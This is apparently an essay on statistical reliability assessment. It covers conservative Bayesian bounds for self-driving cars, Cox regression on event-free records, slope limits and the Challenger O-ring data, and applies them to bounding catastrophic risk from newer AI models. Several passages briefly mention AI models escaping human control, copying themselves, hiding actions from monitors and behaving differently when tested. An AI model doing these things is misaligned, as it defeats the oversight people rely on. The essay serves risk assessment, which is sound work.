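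Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, the developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90 percent confident before any road testing that they have succeeded. The assessor wants to reach 95 percent confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

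The least favourable prior puts the 90 percent probability exactly at the developers' goal and the other 10 percent just above the human death rate. A car slightly worse than a human driver makes the claim false, but it takes more miles to rule out than a much worse car because it is more likely to drive any given distance without a death.

The rest is a calculation with odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and needs odds of 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply them by 19/9, or 2.11. After n clean miles, the multiplier is the probability of a clean record at the developers' goal divided by its probability at the human rate:

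e^(−1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ n) / e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ n) = e^(1.079 × 10⁻⁸ n)

The record multiplies the odds by 2.11 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence that the goal is met, the record has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The saving therefore comes from the initial confidence, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. If this system does not use machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. This is a reasonable basis, but the 69 million figure is justified only if the 90 percent confidence is.

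Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the least favourable prior used in a conservative assessment depends on the claim being assessed and does not describe what the assessor believes. The worst prior for a bound on the death rate may not be the worst for the chance of driving the next million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues warn that using a prior designed for one claim to assess another makes the result too optimistic.

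### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

In 2020, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended the method to a system that replaces an older one and is probably, but not certainly, at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues then applied this idea to self-driving cars. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90 percent confidence at the start that it met the developers' goal. The assessor also has a certain degree of confidence that version B is no worse than A. The least favourable prior now divides its weight among three scenarios:

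| Scenario | Weight if 99% confident that B is no worse | Weight if 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | 89% | 70% |
| Both are slightly worse than a human driver | 10% | 10% |
| A is almost perfect, B is slightly worse than a human driver | 1% | 20% |

If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than version A, A's miles count in full, and the assessor can be 95 percent confident that B is as safe as a human driver before B has driven any miles. If the assessor is only 99 percent certain, B must drive about 19 million miles without a failure to reach the same confidence, and at 80 percent certainty it must drive about 170 million.

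The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles A needed, even though A had no predecessor. This is because the assessor has a weaker starting point for B. The assessor had 90 percent confidence in A from evidence about A itself, but for B has only the belief that it is probably no worse than A.

A longer record for A cannot make up for this. A's clean miles are evidence against both versions being worse than a human driver, since deaths would then have been likely, but not against A being almost perfect and B not, since A's record would probably be clean in that case too. According to Zhao and colleagues' formula, an assessor who is 80 percent sure that B is no worse than A can never be more than about 77 percent confident in B from A's record alone. An extremely long clean record even lowers that confidence, because it makes it more likely that A is exceptionally safe for reasons that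 may not apply to B.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the same approach to a change in driving conditions. It considers a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure and continues there in spring and summer. In its example, difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14 percent of situations in winter and 9 percent in summer, which supports 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. The method counts 1,000 winter situations without a failure as replacing only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. It discounts the winter evidence this heavily even though driving gets easier and the car stays the same. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

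The level of detail in the records can also matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to override the driving software. The monitor can fail by stepping in unnecessarily or by not stepping in when it should. As long as it has never failed, the required number of correct decisions is the same whether or not the records distinguish the two kinds of failure. After a failure, the required numbers can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes the kind of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it.

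A good monitor might be expected to almost never make one kind of mistake, so a single mistake of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who sees only "one failure" misses that evidence. A company therefore gains nothing from detailed records while its failure count is zero, but it needs to have kept them once something goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad would ideally have every decision logged with the software version that made it. Their results apply only between significant software updates, so the records have to show when those updates took place.

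### When a newer version is no worse

Engineers often have good reasons to believe that a software fix has not made a system more dangerous. Suppose a car fails to notice cyclists at one type of junction, and a programmer corrects the fault. The new version is no more dangerous if any faults the correction introduced cause deaths at no higher a rate than the old fault did. Engineers can inspect the changed code, run the new version on recordings of earlier drives and examine every case in which it would have acted differently. The roads and the cars stay the same, so the old miles are still relevant. Safety rules in several industries use this reasoning. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention the "substantial equivalence" that American regulators look for in new medical devices, and the "proven in use" arguments in standards for industrial and automotive safety.

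The argument is weaker when developers retrain a machine-learning component, because retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault. Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining as a significant change that may alter the death rate. An unchanged backup system would help, but the retrained software may make mistakes that the backup was not designed to catch. In their model safety arguments for autonomous systems, written for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask developers to argue separately that any change is adequate in itself and that they have implemented and deployed it correctly.

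Greater ability generally makes a self-driving car safer, because the car hits fewer pedestrians when its software recognises them better. Greater ability may also reduce an AI model's ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice. But it does not reduce the risk of catastrophes that require ability, such as an engineered pandemic or an escape from human control.

For such catastrophes, the hazard is roughly the rate of dangerous attempts, by the model or by people who misuse it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a new model made half as many attempts as its predecessor, but each was four times as likely to succeed, it would be twice as dangerous. To argue that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, a developer would have to show that this hazard had not increased. The developer would need to test how often the new model attempts something dangerous, under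 conditions it cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and whether the safeguards hold up against its abilities. The developer would also need evidence that users are not giving the new model more access or more dangerous tasks than they gave the old one.

The older model's clean record can't replace these tests. If that model was too weak to succeed, its chance of causing a catastrophe was close to zero however often it tried, and however many people tried to misuse it. This matches the scenario where version A is almost perfect and version B is not. Driving software would need an unlucky update to end up there, but between two generations of AI models, the increase in capability could be enough, without any mistake by the developers. Anthropic still draws on the records of earlier models in its risk reports, and a later section examines how much support they give. In conservative Bayesian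 terms, the case for the new model's safety depends on how confident the assessor can be that it is no worse than the old one, and running the old model for longer doesn't raise that confidence.

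## Covariate models and a record with no events

If a system's hazard may rise from one version to the next, exposure from earlier versions helps to bound the newest version's hazard only when something limits the rise. The record itself might provide that limit. Cox regression estimates how steeply a hazard rises with a covariate such as age or dose, but it needs events to do so.

### Cox regression

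Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, wrote the hazard as a product of two parts:

h(t, x) = λ0(t)·e^(βx)

The baseline λ0(t) is the hazard at time t when the covariate x is zero, and it can have any shape. With slope β, each extra unit of x multiplies the hazard by e^β, so a β of 0.69 doubles it and a β of zero leaves it unchanged.

Cox's example uses 42 leukaemia patients in remission, half of whom took the drug 6-MP. All 21 patients in the control group relapsed during the study, compared with 9 of the 21 on the drug. With x = 0 for the drug and x = 1 for the control group, Cox estimated β at 1.65. The hazard of relapse was therefore about 5.2 times as high without the drug, with 95 percent confidence limits of 2.2 and 13.5.

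The estimate comes from looking at each relapse and comparing the patient who relapsed with everyone else who could have. In week 7, one patient on the drug relapsed, at a time when 17 patients on the drug and 12 in the control group were still in remission. All 29 had the same baseline hazard that week, so the baseline cancels out. Given that one of them relapsed, the probability that it was this patient is

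1 / (17 + 12e^β)

In week 17, a control patient relapsed when 10 patients on the drug and 3 in the control group were in remission. The corresponding probability is

e^β / (10 + 3e^β)

The week 7 factor is larger when β is low, and the week 17 factor is larger when β is high. The product of the factors for all the relapses, adjusted for weeks that had several, is now called the partial likelihood. The estimate is the value of β that maximizes it.

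Patients who never relapse appear only in the denominators of the partial likelihood, at the times when other patients relapse. Weeks without a relapse contribute nothing to the estimate of β. Cox explained that the baseline hazard can have any shape, so it might have been zero throughout those weeks, and then nobody would have relapsed whatever the value of β.

If none of the 42 patients had relapsed, the product would have no factors and would equal 1 for every value of β. The record would therefore fit equally well whether the drug prevented relapse, caused it or did nothing, and another ten years of follow-up without a relapse would not change this.

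### Firth's correction

Problems begin before the number of events falls to zero. If only control patients had relapsed, every factor in the partial likelihood would grow with β. The partial likelihood would approach a limit without reaching it, so the best estimate of β would be infinite. Statisticians call this monotone likelihood. According to *Adjusted score functions for monotone likelihood in the Cox regression model* (2020), it arises most often when one category of a covariate has had no events. Software that searches for the maximum stops at some large value of β. In a demonstration by the software company SAS, a contrived covariate received an estimated β of 17 (a hazard ratio of about 25 million) with a standard error of 1,080.

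Heinze and Schemper (2001), in *A solution to the problem of monotone likelihood in Cox regression*, obtained finite estimates by adapting a correction that the statistician David Firth had devised to reduce bias. SAS's *The SURVEYPHREG Procedure* gives the formula. Instead of the log partial likelihood l(β) alone, the analyst maximises

l(β) + ½ log I(β)

Here I(β) is the information, which measures how sharply the events distinguish β from nearby values. At extreme slopes, I(β) falls towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, so the added term penalizes those slopes and pulls the estimate back.

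For example, two machines, one hot and one cool, run side by side until one fails, and the hot one fails first. If e^β is the ratio of the hot machine's hazard to the cool one's, the partial likelihood is e^β/(1 + e^β). This keeps growing with β, so the uncorrected estimate is infinite. The corrected estimate of the ratio is 3, or 21 if the hot machine fails first in all of ten such pairs. But one failure is not enough evidence that heat triples the hazard. It favors higher ratios over lower ones, and the penalty determines the finite value of the estimate.

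The penalty is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior, and with rare events it can reverse the direction of the result. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, applied Firth's correction to a related model of wars between pairs of countries. The data contained 32 wars in about 368,500 observations without new economic sanctions and none in the 26 observations with them. For a simple table like this, the correction amounts to adding half an observation to each cell, which turns zero wars in 26 cases into half a war in 27. The estimated odds of war are then more than 200 times higher when sanctions begin, a statistically significant difference. Even if sanctions multiplied the risk by a hundred, there would be about an 80 percent chance of seeing no war in 26 observations. With a prior centred on no effect instead, the estimate was close to zero and the posterior resembled the prior,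 because the data contained little information about sanctions.

Even Firth's correction fails when there are no events. The information is a sum with one term per event, so it is zero for every β, and the logarithm in Firth's penalty is undefined. An analyst who needs a slope has to get it from outside the record.

### A limit on the slope

Event-free periods are uninformative in Cox regression because the baseline can take any shape. A parametric model restricts that shape. The simplest version assumes that the hazard does not change with time and depends on the covariate as

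h(x) = e^(α + βx)

where α sets the height of the curve and β its steepness. If the record contains exposures T_i at covariate values x_i, its cumulative hazard is the sum of each exposure multiplied by the hazard at that value. A record without events then gives the same kind of inequality as the three software versions did, at 95 percent confidence:

Σ T_i·e^(α + βx_i) ≤ 3

Let u be an untested value above all the x_i. The hazard at each tested value equals the hazard at u multiplied by e^(−β(u − x_i)). Substituting this and dividing by the sum gives

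h(u) ≤ 3 / Σ T_i·e^(−β(u − x_i))

Because u is higher than every tested value, raising β shrinks every term in the sum. If β can be as large as we like, the sum can be as close to zero as we like, and the upper bound on h(u) is infinite. If β cannot exceed some limit B, the worst case is β = B, and the bound is finite:

h(u) ≤ 3 / Σ T_i·e^(−B(u − x_i))

B is the slope limit. The sum is the effective exposure, which discounts each unit of past exposure by the most the hazard could have grown between the tested value and u.

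The bound holds with 95 percent confidence as long as the slope limit is correct. If the hazard at u were above the bound, the hazards at the tested values would have been high enough to give a record with no events less than a 5 percent chance. The argument requires only that the hazard grow on average by no more than a factor of e^B per unit between each tested value and u, so the hazard does not have to follow an exponential curve exactly. A slope limit of zero is the no-worse-than assumption, under which all past exposure counts in full.

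### An example with four levels

Suppose a type of system has accumulated 100 units of exposure at level 1 of some covariate, 200 at level 2, 400 at level 3 and 800 at level 4, all without an event. Its developers want to know the hazard at level 6. The table shows how much each level's exposure counts towards level 6 under three slope limits.

| Level | Exposure | Hazard cannot rise | At most doubles per level | At most tenfold per level |
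|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 12.5 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 8 |
| Effective exposure | | 1,500 | 265.6 | 8.4 |
| Upper bound at level 6 | | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.36 |

*Bounds at 95 percent confidence, in events per unit of exposure. Without a slope limit there is no upper bound.*

All three columns use the same record, but the bound under the tenfold limit is almost 180 times the bound for a hazard that cannot rise. Over ten units of exposure at level 6, the bounds correspond to a 2, 11 and 97 percent probability of at least one event, so the record rules out very little for someone who accepts only the tenfold limit.

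More exposure at the tested levels lowers the bound slowly. Under the tenfold limit, reaching 0.002 would take about 150,000 clean units at level 4, nearly 190 times what the record contains there. Nine clean units at level 6 would bound the hazard there more tightly than the entire record so far does, but collecting them means running the system whose safety is in doubt.

Electronics engineers already convert exposure in this way, though usually in the easier direction, from a hotter test to cooler use. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, a NASA presentation, describes a standard test of 45 parts run for 1,000 hours at 125°C. If none fails, the 95 percent upper bound at that temperature is about 67 failures per million hours. The parts will be used at 55°C, so each test hour counts for more than one hour of use. The conversion factor depends on the activation energy,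 a physical constant that determines how strongly heat speeds up a failure process. Chen's example assumes 0.3 electronvolts, which gives a factor of 6.46 and lowers the bound to about 10 failures per million hours. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, assumes 0.7 electronvolts for the same two temperatures, which gives a factor of 77. That factor would lower the bound for the same 45 parts to about 0.9 failures per million hours.

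The assumed slope therefore changes the bound twelvefold with the same test data. These engineers extrapolate from harsh conditions to mild ones, so the cautious choice is to assume the weaker effect of temperature. Developers extrapolating from weaker AI models to stronger ones would need to assume the steepest slope they cannot rule out.

A slope limit therefore needs its own evidence. Cox concluded that failures at one level of stress can be informative about failures at another only if the basic physical process of failure is the same at both. This is likely only when a single kind of failure predominates. He also stressed how hard it is to infer the mechanism from failure times without studying the process directly. For a chip, physicists can study how heat moves atoms through a wire. There is no comparable theory of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when an AI model gains a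 given amount of capability. The gain might also introduce a new kind of failure. For example, a model that cannot copy itself to another computer has zero hazard from self-copying, so once a stronger model can do it, the ratio between the two hazards is infinite. A limit such as "at most double per level" also depends on how much capability counts as one level, a problem for the section on measuring capability.

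### A Bayesian objection

A Bayesian might object that an infinite bound overstates our ignorance, because nobody considers all slopes equally plausible, and a long record without catastrophes should make anyone somewhat less worried about the next system.

This is correct for many priors. Suppose an analyst is sure that the hazard rises tenfold per level, but thinks the hazard at level 4 is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The record in the example is about 4,200 times as probable under the lower figure, so the analyst's expected hazard at level 6 falls from about 0.5 to just over 0.01. A clean record can also rule out some steep curves. If the hazard were 0.0001 at level 1 and rose tenfold per level, it would be 0.1 at level 4, and 800 units of exposure there would almost certainly have produced an event.

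The record cannot distinguish a flat curve from a steep one that is still low at the highest tested level. For example, a flat curve might have a hazard of 0.0001 at every level, while a steep one has the same hazard at level 4 but rises tenfold per level. The cumulative hazard over the record is 0.15 for the flat curve and 0.084 for the steep one, so the probabilities of a clean record are 86 percent and 92 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.07 in favour of the steep curve, because its hazard was lower at levels 1 to 3. At level 6, however, the steep curve's hazard is 0.01, a hundred times the flat curve's.

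An analyst who began with even odds between the two curves would now give the steep one a 52 percent chance. The clean record would therefore raise the predicted probability of an event in the next 100 units at level 6, from 32 to 33 percent. A longer clean record would raise it further. With ten times as much exposure at every level and still no events, the likelihood ratio favoring the steep curve would be 1.93.

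The record is even less useful for distinguishing one steep curve from another. If the hazard at level 4 is again 0.0001, a thousandfold rise per level makes the clean record only 0.4 percent more probable than a tenfold rise does, even though the two hazards at level 6 differ by a factor of 10,000. In *Technical Appendix for "Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models"*, Rainey (2016) proves for a related model that when the likelihood keeps rising towards a ceiling as a coefficient grows, the posterior for very large values of that coefficient is proportional to the prior. The same reasoning applies here once the hazard at level 4 is fixed, so the record barely changes the relative probabilities that the analyst's prior gave to extreme slopes.

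A Bayesian can still reach a finite bound at level 6 by using a prior that makes extreme slopes improbable. Such a prior restricts the slope less rigidly than a fixed limit does, but it needs the same kind of justification. Rainey advises researchers to work out what a prior implies about the quantities of interest before computing the posterior, and to check whether those implications match what they already know. In the four-level example, that means stating what the prior implies about the hazard at level 6. Rainey opposes judging a prior by whether its posterior looks reasonable, because doing so biases the conclusions. Researchers may be strongly tempted to do this when the record constrains the answer so little.

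### Hazards that change with time

In the parametric model, the hazard at a given level is constant over time. Chen assumes the same for electronic parts, and notes that the calculated limit is still an upper bound if the failure rate is falling. If the rate is rising, the bound on the average rate during the test can be too low for the period after the test.

Engineers often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull model, in which the cumulative hazard up to time t is proportional to t^k. The shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. If a period passes without failures, its cumulative hazard is at most 3, as before, and the cumulative hazard of the next period of the same length is at most 3(2^k − 1), which is 3 for k = 1, 9 for k = 2 and 21 for k = 3. Without an upper limit on k, the next period has no bound, just as level 6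 had none without a limit on the slope.

Engineers cannot estimate k from a record without failures, so they take it from other sources. The statistician Wayne Nelson derived confidence limits for a known k, and recommends them when there are few or no failures and similar data provide a value. Minitab's *How to perform a reliability analysis with few or no failures*, a guide to statistical software, likewise calls for a historical value, and the software computes its bounds assuming that value is accurate. Earlier pumps of similar design may be a good source for a new model of pump, but there may be no similar data for a new kind of hazard.

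The hazard from a given AI model can change as the world around it changes. Companies may connect the model to more of their systems, and criminals may find better ways to misuse it. Defenders may also improve their systems, which would lower the hazard. If the hazard can grow only by a limited amount each year, older exposure can be discounted in the same way as exposure at lower levels. Suppose use of the model is steady and its hazard can at most double each year. A day of exposure from one year ago then counts as half a day now, and a day from ten years ago as about a minute and a half. Even an endless clean record would count as only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, years of exposure under present conditions, so the upper bound on today's hazard could never fall below about 2.1 events a year.

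### When capability, time and safeguards rise together

The hazard of advanced AI probably depends on capability, on calendar time and on safeguards. A model with all three could be written as

h = e^(α + βx + γt − δs)

where x is capability, t is time, s is the strength of the safeguards, and β, γ and δ are their effects. Now suppose that each new level of capability arrives a year after the last and that developers add one unit of safeguards each time. The three covariates then rise in step, and the hazard along the record depends only on the combination β + γ − δ. No analysis of that record can separate the three effects.

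For example, perhaps neither capability nor safeguards matter, and the hazard is 0.0001 throughout. Or perhaps each level of capability multiplies the hazard by ten and each unit of safeguards divides it by ten, which also gives 0.0001 throughout. Both explanations assign the same probability to every possible record, even one with a hundred catastrophes. Their predictions differ only when capability and safeguards stop rising together. If developers reach level 6 with the safeguards of level 4, the hazard is still 0.0001 under the first explanation, but 0.01 under the second.

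Cox regression has the same limitation. If everyone at risk at the moment of a failure has the same x, then e^(βx) appears in both the numerator and every term of the denominator, so β cancels. To separate the effect of capability from that of time, an analyst needs models of different capability in use at the same date. Older and newer AI models do run side by side, so such comparisons are possible in principle, but they require events. A common rule of thumb is that a regression needs about ten events per covariate, which would mean about thirty catastrophes for three covariates, although some studies find that five to nine events per covariate can be enough.

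Developers can break the pattern for less serious failures. They can run the same model with and without a safeguard, or put an old model behind new safeguards, and count how often each combination does something it should not. OpenAI broke the pattern when it switched off standard safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but without a matching run with the safeguards on, the tests cannot show how much the safeguards would have helped. Applying such results to catastrophes also requires assuming that a safeguard reduces rare, severe failures as much as it reduces common ones. The effect of a safeguard may also depend on capability. A monitor that catches nearly every attempt by today's models to hide their actions may miss most attempts by a stronger model, in which case δ is smaller at level 6 than at level 4.

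A slope limit therefore has to include an assumption about how safeguards change. "The hazard at most doubles per level" could be reasonable for a period in which safeguards improved with every model, but badly wrong for one in which they fell behind. If the UN panel is right that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, a limit inferred from years when they did would be too low for the next models, even if capability and hazard are related exactly as before.

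## The Challenger launch: predicting O-ring failure at an untested temperature

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, NASA had never lost a shuttle in flight, but hot gas had damaged the seals of its booster rockets on several flights, at known temperatures. Engineers could therefore estimate how steeply the damage rose as the temperature fell, whereas a record with no events leaves the slope unknown and the upper bound infinite. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, just below freezing and 22 degrees colder than the coldest joint on any earlier flight. Estimates for that temperature still depended on which curve an analyst fitted to the data.

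### The record before the launch

Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, built each of the two boosters in segments. Three field joints connected each booster's segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint. When the motor ignited, internal pressure widened the gap in the joint, and the rings had to move outwards to keep it sealed. On 28 January the seal in one of the right booster's joints failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven to that joint.

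Simonoff (1999), in a statistics handout, lists the temperature and the number of damaged rings for 23 earlier flights, each with six primary rings.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

The Presidential Commission explains that these temperatures are estimates from a thermal model of the booster's surface, which uses air temperature as one input. On the 53°F flight, the air had warmed to 66°F by launch time, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation*, but the rings were still cold from the nights before. For Challenger, the commission put the air at 36°F and the coldest point of the failed joint at 28°F, plus or minus five degrees. The air was 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the joint was about 25 degrees colder.

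### Plotting only the flights with damage

The night before the launch, engineers and managers at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the forecast in a three-hour teleconference. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe it in the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), which is reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*. The participants had a plot of the number of damaged rings against temperature, but it showed only the seven flights with damage. The points formed a rough U, with three damaged rings at 53°F, one each at the temperatures in between, and two at 75°F. (Simonoff counts two for the coldest flight because he leaves out a secondary ring.) Those who relied on the plot concluded that the flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

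Some participants disagreed, including Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's first written advice was not to launch below 53°F. Thiokol's management then reversed that advice, although its engineers still objected. In the final recommendation, management described the temperature data as inconclusive.

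The plot left out 16 flights because its makers thought that flights without damage said nothing about the effect of temperature. But a plot of only damaged flights shows a 100 percent damage rate at every temperature, so it cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely. Across all 23 flights, damage occurred on all four below 65°F and on three of the 19 above it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 1 in 253. The pattern is clear, although that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after looking at the data.

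Cherry wonders whether the participants would have read even the partial plot correctly if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. That flight alone formed the right-hand arm of the plot's U shape.

### The logistic model

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what a statistician could have told the teleconference using only the data available that night. They treated the 138 joints on the 23 flights as independent trials and modelled the chance p that a joint's primary ring erodes at temperature t:

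ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of erosion. When b is negative, each degree of cooling multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^(−b), while p follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The erosion data contain seven events, since they exclude the flight at 75°F on which gas blew past two rings without eroding them. In the curve fitted to these data, the odds rise by about 20 percent per degree of cooling.

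*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) reports that the analysis produced a distribution for p at 31°F with a median of 0.95, a mean of 0.88 and a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1. The interval comes from a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates many new records from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each, and observes how much the prediction varies. This method accounts for error in a and b, but not for the possibility that the true curve has another shape, because every simulated record comes from a logistic curve.

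Erosion is a precursor, and most eroded rings had done no further harm. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley therefore combined the chance of erosion with estimates of how often an eroded ring would lead to catastrophe. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The record of catastrophes alone could not have supported this comparison. Twenty-three flights without a loss give a 95 percent upper bound of 12 percent per flight, but only for launches in the same mix of temperatures as those flights. They give no bound for a launch at 31°F.

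Teachers still use these data, sometimes with more confidence than the data justify. A BYU-Idaho course page fits a logistic curve to whether each flight had any damage, obtains a probability of 0.9996 at 31°F, and concludes that a failure was certain. That precision depends on the logistic curve holding exactly at 22 degrees below the coldest observation.

### Other curves through the same flights

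In 1991, Michael Lavine replied to the 1989 analysis by fitting other curves to the same data. Two common alternatives are the probit curve, which takes its S-shape from the normal distribution, and the complementary log-log curve, which approaches 100 percent much faster. The table gives the chance that a joint's primary ring erodes, with each curve fitted by maximum likelihood to the seven events in 138 joints.

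| Joint temperature | Probit | Logistic | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 65°F | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 55°F | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| 45°F | 59% | 68% | 80% |
| 31°F | 93% | 96% | over 99.99% |

*Shuttles had flown at 53°F to 81°F, so the last two rows are extrapolations.*

Within the observed temperature range, the curves differ by about one percentage point, which is far too little for 23 flights to distinguish them. At 45°F they differ by 21 points. The gap narrows again at 31°F only because no probability can exceed 100 percent. At that temperature, the chance that a joint has no erosion is 7 percent on the probit curve, 4 percent on the logistic curve and less than one in ten million on the third curve.

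Lavine also estimated the probability of erosion without assuming a curve. According to Draper, he assumed little more than that the joints fail independently and that erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. Under these assumptions, every probability from 0.33 to 1 at 31°F fits the data equally well. The lower limit is one third because two of six joints had eroded at 53°F, and the probability can't be lower at 31°F.

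Draper averaged over six models. He gave them equal probability at the start, then updated these probabilities according to how well each model fitted the flight data.

| Model | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F | Probability after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic | 90% | 29% |
| Probit | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic, with leak-check pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared | 54% | 6% |
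| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

The flights do provide strong evidence against the last model, which some participants in the teleconference had favoured. The six models average 88 percent, the same as the mean in the 1989 analysis, but the 90 percent interval now runs from 33 to 100 percent. Nobody had tested a joint at 31°F, but Draper calculates that this distribution contains about as much information as one joint tested at that temperature. The 1989 distribution was equivalent to about three such joints.

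The temperature-squared model deserves more attention than its 6 percent probability would normally justify. It fits the flights about as well as the plain logistic curve, but its predictions at 31°F are spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the difference between the two models' probabilities comes from a term in Draper's formula that penalises each extra parameter. Preferring simple models is often sensible, but here that preference determines how much weight an alarming or reassuring extrapolation receives, and the flight data have almost no effect on that weight.

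The fourth model raises a separate difficulty. Before each launch, technicians tested the joints for leaks with pressurised gas, and over the years they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The Presidential Commission found anomalies in the field joints on 14 percent of flights at the lowest pressure and 56 percent at the highest. It concluded that the stronger test could open paths for hot gas through the putty that shielded the rings. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley found no strong relationship between test pressure and erosion. An analyst who considered temperature alone would still have had to assume that the test had not changed how the rings responded to cold.

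Averaging also accounts only for the models included in it. Draper applied the same method to forecasts of the 1986 oil price, using ten economic models and twelve scenarios. The combined distribution had a median of $39 a barrel and assigned less than 1 percent probability to a price as low as the actual one, about $13. This was still much better than the usual reliance on one central scenario, which implied a range of $27 to $51.

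### The convex hull test

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask what would have happened under conditions unlike any on record. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) proved that the farther a prediction lies from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. They also proposed a simple test for extrapolation, which checks whether the new conditions fall outside the convex hull of the observed covariates.

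With one covariate, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest observed values. For the shuttle, that interval is 53°F to 81°F, so 31°F lies outside it. With two covariates, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph, and a case can lie outside it even if each of its values has been observed before. Suppose developers have released AI models with capability and safeguards both at level 1, both at level 2 and both at level 3. These three points lie on a line, so the hull is just the line segment joining them. A model with level 3 capability and level 1 safeguards lies outside it, although developers have released models with each of those levels separately.

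The test uses only the covariates, not the outcomes, so an analyst can apply it before choosing a model, even to a record with no events. A case outside the hull fails the test. According to King and Zeng's abstract, its prediction is then sensitive to at least some modelling choices that have no empirical support. The prediction may still be correct. An analyst can't use the test to choose between competing curves, and it gives the same result for 52°F and 31°F unless the analyst also measures their distance from the hull. A single unusual flight can extend the hull a long way, and the test leaves out any covariate that nobody recorded.

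A prediction can be unreliable even inside the hull of the tested conditions, as cancer tests of chemicals show. Suppose 5 of 50 rats develop tumours at a high dose and none of the untreated rats do. At a thousandth of that dose, the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is proportional to the dose, but 1 in 10 million if it is proportional to the square of the dose. The estimates differ a thousandfold, although the low dose lies between zero and the tested dose. Testing another 50 rats at half the dose would hardly help to choose between the two rules, since the expected number with tumours is 2.5 under the first and 1.25 under the second. In 1986 the United States Environmental Protection Agency adopted a default model that is close to a straight line at low doses. Under its 2005 guidelines, the agency draws a straight line to zero from a dose near the bottom of the observed range, unless there is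 good evidence that the way the chemical causes cancer implies another curve. The straight line is a cautious policy under uncertainty, and it overstates the risk if the true curve bends upwards.

### What knowledge of the rubber adds

NASA would still have had to decide whether to launch if it had refused to extrapolate, and a rough estimate can be good enough for a decision. Draper found that allowing for more models strengthened the case against launching, because it left even more of the probability above any acceptable level of risk. Thiokol first advised waiting for 53°F, which didn't require fitting a curve. Waiting would have delayed the launch but kept it at the edge of the observed range.

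Engineers also knew that a squeezed O-ring returns to its round shape more slowly when it is cold, which the flights could not have taught them. The Presidential Commission found that a ring at 75°F is five times as responsive as one at 30°F. This supports Lavine's assumption that cold never lowers the risk, and that assumption alone has practical consequences. If each of six independent joints has at least a one-in-three chance of erosion, the chance that at least one erodes is 91 percent or more.

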